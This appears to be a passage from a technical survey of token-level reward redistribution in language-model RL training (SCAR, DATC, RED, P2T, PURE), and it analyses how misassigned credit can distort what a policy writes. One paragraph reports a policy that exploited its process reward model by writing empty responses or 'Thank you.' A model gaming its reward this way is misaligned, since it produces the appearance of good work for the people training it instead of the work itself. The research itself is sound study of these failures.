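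Some of P2T's advantage comes from the process reward model, which GRPO does not use. Giving every token its step's score raised the Qwen2.5-Math-7B average from 48.0 to 50.6, and weighting the tokens raised it to 53.8. The gain from weighting is surprisingly large for a bonus that averages 1% of the reward in a 50-token step.

The choice of filler also affects accuracy. Using the end-of-turn token as filler gave an accuracy of 50.3, slightly below the 50.6 without token weights. Wu and colleagues suggest that this token affects the judgment being measured because it signals a finished answer. An all-zero embedding gave 51.4, and the average embedding of the vocabulary gave 52.5.

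### Why wrong credits can still help

Hu and colleagues compared several methods on the same policy, Qwen3-14B-Base, after light fine-tuning. The AlpacaEval column gives the share of comparisons won against reference answers:

| Training | Reward | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% |
| DATC, weights shuffled within each response | 10.73 | 32.6% |
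| DATC, direction ignored | −4.02 | 1.5% |

Shuffling keeps the same weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens, which removes DATC's gain. Ignoring direction uses only the sizes of the gradients and leaves the policy's win rate below the 7.0% it had before training. RED and P2T do much worse here than in their own papers. Those papers mostly use other settings (PPO and RLOO for RED, process reward models for P2T), so the result may not apply there. Tuning may also have favoured the new method.

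Across four starting models, DATC had a higher average than GRPO on every measure, including win rates on two sets of prompts. The gains were small for Qwen3-14B-Instruct, where the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs. On Llama-3.1-8B-Base, DATC earned more reward than GRPO with shorter responses, which averaged 498 tokens near the end of training compared with GRPO's 605, so longer responses do not explain its higher reward.

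The shuffling result seems to conflict with a test of RED. Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal variation between the rewards, and adjusted the last token's reward to keep the total the same. Training on these noisy rewards still worked better than training on an undivided score.

The algorithms probably explain much of the difference. Under PPO with an undivided score, the critic must predict a distant reward, and its early predictions are poor. Giving parts of the reward earlier makes this easier, even if the parts are wrong. Chan and colleagues found that the critic's error fell sharply with ABC. When they forced film reviews to run to 140–160 tokens, ordinary PPO often lost a good policy it had already found, while training stayed stable with every dense reward, including the even split. GRPO has no critic and already gives every token the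 same advantage, so an even split of DATC's weights is equivalent to GRPO, and any gain has to come from putting the weights in the right places.

Faster learning is therefore weak evidence that a method's credits are accurate, especially under PPO. The noise test also covers only random errors, which tend to cancel over many responses. A method that always credits "fails" with the effect of "never fails" errs in the same direction each time, so those errors don't cancel.

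### Where joint effects go

None of the six methods uses interaction terms. Each rewards single tokens or spans, so it has to assign any joint effect to them. In the "never fails" game, each word scores −1 alone and the phrase scores 2. RED gives −1 to "never" and 3 to "fails", because the word that completes a group gets the group's whole joint effect. SCAR gives each word 1, and ABC divides the 2 according to attention. If the phrase is a complete step and P2T uses exact influences instead of gradients, masking either word lowers the score by 3, so both words get the same bonus and a reward of 2.5.

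Zhang's survey describes two related methods that also credit single units, applying leave-one-out credit to each turn of an agent's work. Larger units, such as SCAR's phrases, help only when the interacting words are in the same unit.

Even with an interaction term, a developer would have to choose where to assign it, because the optimiser updates tokens. At order two, the Shapley-Taylor index gives −1 to each word and 4 to the pair. If the developer added the 4 to the reward for "fails", the rewards would be −1 and 3, the same as with RED. Splitting it equally would give 1 and 1, as with SCAR. The developer could also give both words the phrase score of 2 as a shared advantage, so that the optimiser reinforces or suppresses them together.

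## What happens when the wrong span is reinforced

When credit goes to the wrong span, the effect on the policy's writing depends on which credits the optimiser counts for each token and on what else the policy could have written at that point.

### From credit to probability

At each position, a language model gives every candidate token a logit and turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the policy chooses token a and the optimiser weights the update by a number A. As Hu and colleagues derive for their method DATC, the logit of each candidate b then changes in proportion to

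$$A\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[b=a]-p(b)\bigr)$$

where p(b) is the candidate's probability before the update and the bracketed 1 counts only for the chosen token. If two candidates each have a probability of 50%, A is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the chosen token's logit rises by 0.1 and the other's falls by 0.1. The chosen token's probability goes from 50% to 55%. (The formula treats positions as independent. A real network shares its parameters across positions, so an update also affects other text.)

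Over many samples, the average change in a candidate's logit is proportional to

$$p(b)\,\bigl(Q(b)-\bar Q\bigr)$$

Here Q(b) is the average weight that the optimiser uses when the policy chooses b, and Q̄ is the average over all candidates at that position. A token becomes more likely if its Q is above Q̄. A token with negative credit can therefore become more likely if the alternatives have even lower weights on average.

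For PPO, the weight is the reward-to-go minus the critic's prediction. Reward-to-go leaves out the rewards of earlier tokens because the current token normally can't affect them, so they would add the same amount to Q for every candidate and cancel. This reasoning requires each reward to depend only on the text up to its own token. Shapley credits don't meet that condition, since an early word's credit averages over contexts that include later words.

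### A reversal after "never"

Suppose a policy reviewing a film has written "never" and must now choose between "disappoints" and "surprises". With invented scores and filler at 0, "never" alone scores −1:

| | "never disappoints" | "never surprises" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the second word alone | −3 | 1 |
| Score of the phrase | 2 | −1 |
| Shapley credit of "never" | 2 | −1.5 |
| Shapley credit of the second word | 0 | 0.5 |
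| Prefix difference for "never" | −1 | −1 |
| Prefix difference for the second word | 3 | 0 |

"Disappoints" lowers the score by 3 when added first and raises it by 3 when added after "never", so its Shapley credit is 0. "Surprises" adds 1 when added first and nothing after "never", so its credit is 0.5. The reward-to-go at the second word is only that word's credit, so training on it makes "surprises" more likely, even though "never disappoints" scores 3 points higher than "never surprises".

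The credits still add up to the correct totals. "Never" receives 2 in one phrase and −1.5 in the other, but the optimiser doesn't use that difference when it updates the second word. PPO's critic doesn't help, because it predicts from the text before the second word, which is the same in both phrases.

The error can spread to the first word. If the policy picks "disappoints" with probability q, opening with "never" has an average value of 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1. When q is one half, this is 0.5, which is better than an alternative opening with a value of 0. As training lowers q below one third, "never" becomes the worse opening, and the policy learns to avoid the double negative. Even a policy that wrote "never disappoints" 99% of the time would slowly drift away from it, because its rare samples of "surprises" would receive more reward.

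In the mixed reward of SCAR, the method from Cao and colleagues, let α be the share paid as Shapley credits and R the full score. The reward-to-go of any span is then

$$R-\alpha\,\Phi_{\text{earlier}}$$

where Φ is the sum of the credits of all earlier spans. This gives 2 − 2α for "disappoints" and −1 + 1.5α for "surprises", so the order reverses when α is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 for film reviews and helpful answers, and to 1 for summaries. At 0.8, the values are 0.4 and 0.2. The better word wins, but by 0.2 instead of 3. At 1, it loses.

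More generally, the order of two continuations reverses when α exceeds the difference in their full scores divided by the difference in the credit they give to earlier text. The 6/7 threshold applies only to this phrase, and other cases have lower thresholds.

### What the invariance proofs cover

Cao and colleagues state a theorem that seems to rule this out: a policy is optimal under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original reward. Their proof, in Appendix A, begins with a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on *potential-based shaping*. A potential is a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, here the text so far. Without discounting, adding Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at every step leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

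The appendix says that SCAR's extra reward must have this form, but never constructs a potential. Instead, it proves that the credits add up to the full score, so every response earns the same undiscounted total as before. Every policy therefore has the same expected total under both rewards, and the best policy is the same. That conclusion is correct for the objective as written.

This does not mean that training moves towards that policy. The same proof would cover a scheme that assigned the finished response's entire score to its first token. The response's total reward would not change, but the reward-to-go of every later token would be zero, so the judge would provide no training signal for those tokens.

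A better proof could not supply the missing potential either, because a potential must assign one fixed number to the text "never", while SCAR gives that word a reward of 2 or −1.5 depending on what follows.

The proof for attention-based credit has a similar gap. Chan and colleagues define the potential as the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the text so far. Both quantities come from the finished response, so the same opening can have different potentials depending on how it continues. Chan and colleagues point out that the opening determines the finished response if the policy always picks its most likely token, and they suggest averaging over responses when the policy samples. But the method assigns credit from a single sampled response.

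Attention credits can rank words from two responses in the opposite order to the responses' scores when both scores are positive, but not when the scores have opposite signs. If 20% of the attention falls on the last word of a response scoring 2, and 60% on the last word of a response scoring 1, those words receive credits of 0.4 and 0.6.

Prefix differences do have a valid potential, namely the reward model's score for the text so far. Li and colleagues use this to argue that their method, RED, preserves the optimal policy. The prompt's own score, which RED's total leaves out, is the same for every response to that prompt. The intermediate scores cancel, which leaves

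$$\text{reward-to-go of token }t=R(y)-R(y_{<t})$$

The subtracted score is the same for every candidate at position t. For a plain policy gradient, the average update is therefore exactly the one that the undivided score would produce. This holds even if the reward model scores unfinished text badly, because such errors add noise without favouring any candidate. (PPO's clipping and its imperfect critic add approximations of their own.)

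The warning about later text predates all these methods. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that redistributing a reward without changing its total preserves the optimal policies, and the proofs for SCAR and RED rest on similar reasoning. But the *RUDDER* appendix discusses a scheme in which the reward at each step depends on the next action. They call this scheme non-causal and say it cannot be used directly to choose the best current action. For their own method, they considered integrated gradients but preferred differences between consecutive predictions, partly because attributions that use later information tend to have high variance.

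The rewards in RUDDER are changes in the predicted final score. If the policy follows "never" with "disappoints" half the time and "surprises" the other half, the expected final score after "never" is 0.5. "Disappoints" then gets a reward of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and "surprises" gets −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The gap is 3, as with prefix differences, and RUDDER doesn't need a judge to score "never" by itself.

More recent work sometimes states the limit openly. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by how much the policy's prediction at that position changes once the policy sees the rest of the response and the verdict on it. The paper proves that the update is unbiased without the weights, but notes that the guarantee no longer applies with them because they depend on the sampled response, so the method optimises a substitute objective.

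The bias did little visible harm in their tests. An 8-billion-parameter model trained 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as with GRPO, using one response per prompt instead of eight. Accuracy was comparable overall, higher in mathematics and lower in programming and a text-based household game, though each method had only one training run. One reason for the limited harm may be that the weights are never negative, so a response that scores above the baseline has all its weighted tokens reinforced. Training therefore can't favor "never surprises" over "never disappoints" if the baseline lies between their scores.

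### A concession with negative credit

Cao and colleagues print one example of SCAR's credits for a film review. The prompt was "While some scenes were", and the policy continued with "initially disturbing to sit through" before turning to praise for a powerful and moving story. These are some of the credits:

| Word | Credit |
|---|---|
| "initially" | +0.8 |
| "disturbing" | −0.5 |
| "to" | −0.1 |
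| "sit" | −1.8 |
| "through" | −0.8 |
| "powerful" | +2.2 |
| "moving" | +4.0 |

The credits for the five words of the concession add up to −2.4, and all the credits add up to 9.6. Cao and colleagues present the negative numbers as an advantage over attention-based credit, which put most of the reward on the final full stop. In their view, "disturbing to sit through" lowers the perceived sentiment and should lose reward.

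One objection is that the concession serves the whole sentence. The review praises the disturbing scenes for contributing to the story, which makes little sense unless it has first called them disturbing. A reader may also trust praise more when it comes with a reservation. In one version of the earlier concession game, the complaint about the plot had negative credit even though it raised the score.

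The published credits don't show whether the concession helped or hurt the review's score. The judge was a sentiment classifier, which may give higher scores to reviews without complaints. In that case the negative credit is accurate, and any fault is in using such a judge to train a reviewer. Rescoring the review with a milder phrase in place of "disturbing to sit through" would test this, but the paper doesn't report doing so. The prompt also makes a contrast hard to avoid, so the example doesn't show that the policy would concede a point unprompted.

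The negative credits also don't mean that training suppresses these words. If all the reward came from the credits, the reward-to-go would be 8.8 at "disturbing" and 9.4 at "sit". Both are large because they include the credit for the praise that follows. The first word of a response always has the full score as its reward-to-go, so training compares an opening concession fairly with other openings. Weighting each token by its own credit alone would penalize the concession more.

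### Likely effects on writing

The following effects are predictions. None of the training studies discussed here counted concessions, caveats or negations before and after training.

The Shapley value splits joint effects equally, so a later span gets at most half the credit for changing what earlier text contributes. This puts qualifications at a disadvantage, because their main function is to change the effect of earlier text.

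Suppose a policy has written "The acting is superb", which scores 2, and can either stop or add "although the plot is thin". The addition scores −2 alone, but the judge rewards candour and gives the full sentence 3. The concession's Shapley credit is −2 + 3/2 = −0.5, compared with 0 for stopping, so training on Shapley credit alone favours leaving it out even though it raises the score by a point. Training still favours stopping whenever α is above 2/3, which includes the 0.8 that Cao and colleagues used.

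**Lost and detached caveats.** In the tablet example, the advice scores −2 without its condition and 2 with it, and the condition gets a credit of 2. Suppose the policy could instead follow the advice with a friendly remark that adds 2.5 by itself and doesn't interact with the advice. The remark earns more than the condition, although the response scores only 0.5 and leaves the unsafe advice unqualified. This remains true when α is above 3/4. At 0.8, for example, the remark earns 2.1 and the condition earns 2.

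A policy might also learn to write the condition without any advice to limit, because the reward goes to the condition's own tokens. This seems less likely, since the judge scores each response separately and a condition on its own would earn nothing. The policy would have to carry the habit over from responses where the condition was useful.

"Surprises" won because half its credit came from its effect without "never". Any word that sounds positive in isolation has this advantage, even where the context cancels or reverses its positive meaning. Over a long training run, the policy might therefore write more plain praise and fewer sentences whose meaning depends on several words together.

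It is hard to say how large these effects would be. They depend on strong interactions between spans, and most spans in a typical response probably interact weakly. The full score still counts at the first token, and at every token when α is below 1. SCAR raised the reward on all three of its tasks, so reversals can't have dominated there. But average rewards could rise while a small share of sentences got worse, and a sentiment classifier might not give a lower score when a response loses its concessions.

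### Evidence from related experiments

Three studies are relevant to this question, but none tests it. In one, Wu and colleagues compared signed and unsigned credits in P2T, their method for mathematical reasoning. P2T's usual bonus ignores the sign of a token's influence. The signed version adds the bonus for tokens that raise the step's score and subtracts it for those that lower it. If accurate negative credits were as valuable as SCAR's example suggests, the signed version should do better.

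Keeping the sign lowered average accuracy from 53.8 to 52.6, still above the 50.6 from step scores alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative terms within a step are unbalanced. If 60% of the influence in a good step is positive and 40% negative, the signed bonuses add up to a fifth of the unsigned total, so the two versions also differ in how much reward they give.

This is weak evidence against negative credit. The default bonus is at most half the step's score, so even the signed version gives a positive reward to every token in a good step. The choice of process reward model also affected accuracy more than the sign did, moving it between 50.0 and 53.8.

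*Stop Summation* also shows how quickly training can fail when it adds up rewards for separate parts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems, using a process reward model to score each step. One incorrect solution had three steps of general thinking followed by six steps of working. When each step's reward was added to the rewards of all later steps, the thinking steps totalled 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every working step had a negative total. Two of the working steps had individually scored 0.90 and 0.70, but the penalties for later errors outweighed those scores. Training on these totals rewards a model for thinking about problems without solving them.

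With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The proposed alternative, PURE, uses the lowest step reward as the value of the whole solution. Every step up to the worst one gets that minimum, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation of this rule. With PURE, accuracy reached 49.3%, and adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%.

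The minimum rule only delayed reward hacking. Without verified answers, the policy began to exploit the reward model around step 270, eventually producing empty responses or replies such as "Thank you." The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these steps high scores even though no solution followed.

These step rewards differ from Shapley credits, which must add up to the judge's score for the full response. A policy can raise the sum of step rewards by writing more steps that look good. The collapse therefore shows that summing rewards for parts can misdirect a policy, but it doesn't show that interactions between words caused the collapse. The minimum rule wouldn't suit most prose. One false step can ruin a proof, but in "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", the rule would base the value of the whole sentence on the complaint alone.

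The third study, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), concerns the judge's internals. It splits a reward model's score into layer contributions that sum exactly to the score. Nadaf then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how far the score moved. The additive contributions did not predict these effects. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for the other.

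In one example, the last layers made the largest contributions, but swapping the first layers had the largest effects. This is partly expected, because early layers also act through everything after them. The test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities, and it ranked network components, not words. Still, it shows that contributions can add up exactly to a judge's score and yet poorly predict the effects of an intervention.

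### Remedies

Larger spans prevent the reversal after "never" if each phrase is one unit. "Never disappoints" then earns 2 and "never surprises" earns −1, and reward-to-go gives both words in each phrase that phrase's value. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) takes a hierarchical approach, giving the tokens within each segment positive shares that add up to one. This division does not correct for interactions between segments.

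Larger spans can make things worse. In the example about the superb acting, "although the plot is thin" had a credit of −0.5 as one unit. Suppose "although" is a separate part, and any two parts score the sum of their separate effects. "Although" then gets 1 and "the plot is thin" gets −1, so adding the whole clause earns 0, the same as stopping. As one unit, the clause earns less than stopping. The result depends on whether the span also includes the remark about the acting. If the span grows to cover the whole response, the developer is back to an undivided score.

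Prefix differences avoid the reversal for spans of any length, because a later span receives its entire joint effect with earlier text. They make poor explanations because they depend on word order. In both phrases, "never" gets −1 and the second word gets everything else. This dependence is an advantage for training, because the policy also chooses its words in order, and "never" is already fixed when it picks the next one. Shapley's symmetry axiom treats the two words as interchangeable, which is reasonable for explaining a finished phrase but not for training a policy that writes it one word at a time.

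Removing the bias does not guarantee good results. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, RED did much worse than GRPO with its undivided score, possibly in part because scoring unfinished text is noisy. Predicting the final score, as RUDDER does, should be less noisy if the predictor is good, but it requires training another model.

**A retained final reward** reduces the error in proportion to the share kept. With half the reward at the end, "disappoints" scores 1.25 higher than "surprises", and the helpful concession and the safety condition also score higher than their alternatives. No single share is safe for every text, though, and a larger final reward gives up some of the faster learning that motivated the method. Wu and colleagues similarly keep each step's full score to limit the damage from noisy attributions. A final reward can also be too small or too rare to prevent failure.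 In PURE's tests, training with summed step rewards collapsed at step 25 even when a tenth of the problems had verified answers.

Another way to keep attribution from overriding the final score is to let the score set the sign of every token's update and use attribution only for the size, as DATC does. DATC also caps its weights at 4, which worked better than the alternatives Hu and colleagues tried. The AlpacaEval win rate was about 8 percentage points lower with a cap of 2 and about 4 points lower with a cap of 8. A cap limits reversals between two good responses but can't rule them out. If the better response has an advantage of 2 and a weight of ¼ at some token, and the weaker one has an advantage of 1 and a weight of 4, the weaker response gets the larger update there.

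**Group credit** would use the interaction itself, but as with "never fails", the rewards depend on where the developer assigns it. Splitting the pair effect equally brings back the reversal. Assigning it all to the second word prevents the reversal, but where prefix scores are available, prefix differences do the same without a search for groups. Group credit is more useful for showing a developer which spans depend on each other.

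To check whether reversals occur in a real run, a developer could stop a sample of responses partway, have the policy write two endings for each, and rank the endings by final score and by reward-to-go. The share of pairs ranked differently directly measures the problem. For those pairs, rewriting the suspect span in natural language and scoring the full response again would show whether the error lies in the credit or the judge. To test the predictions about writing, the developer could train a second policy from the same starting point on the undivided score, then check whether the policy trained on Shapley credits uses fewer concessions, conditions and double negatives in responses with similar scores.
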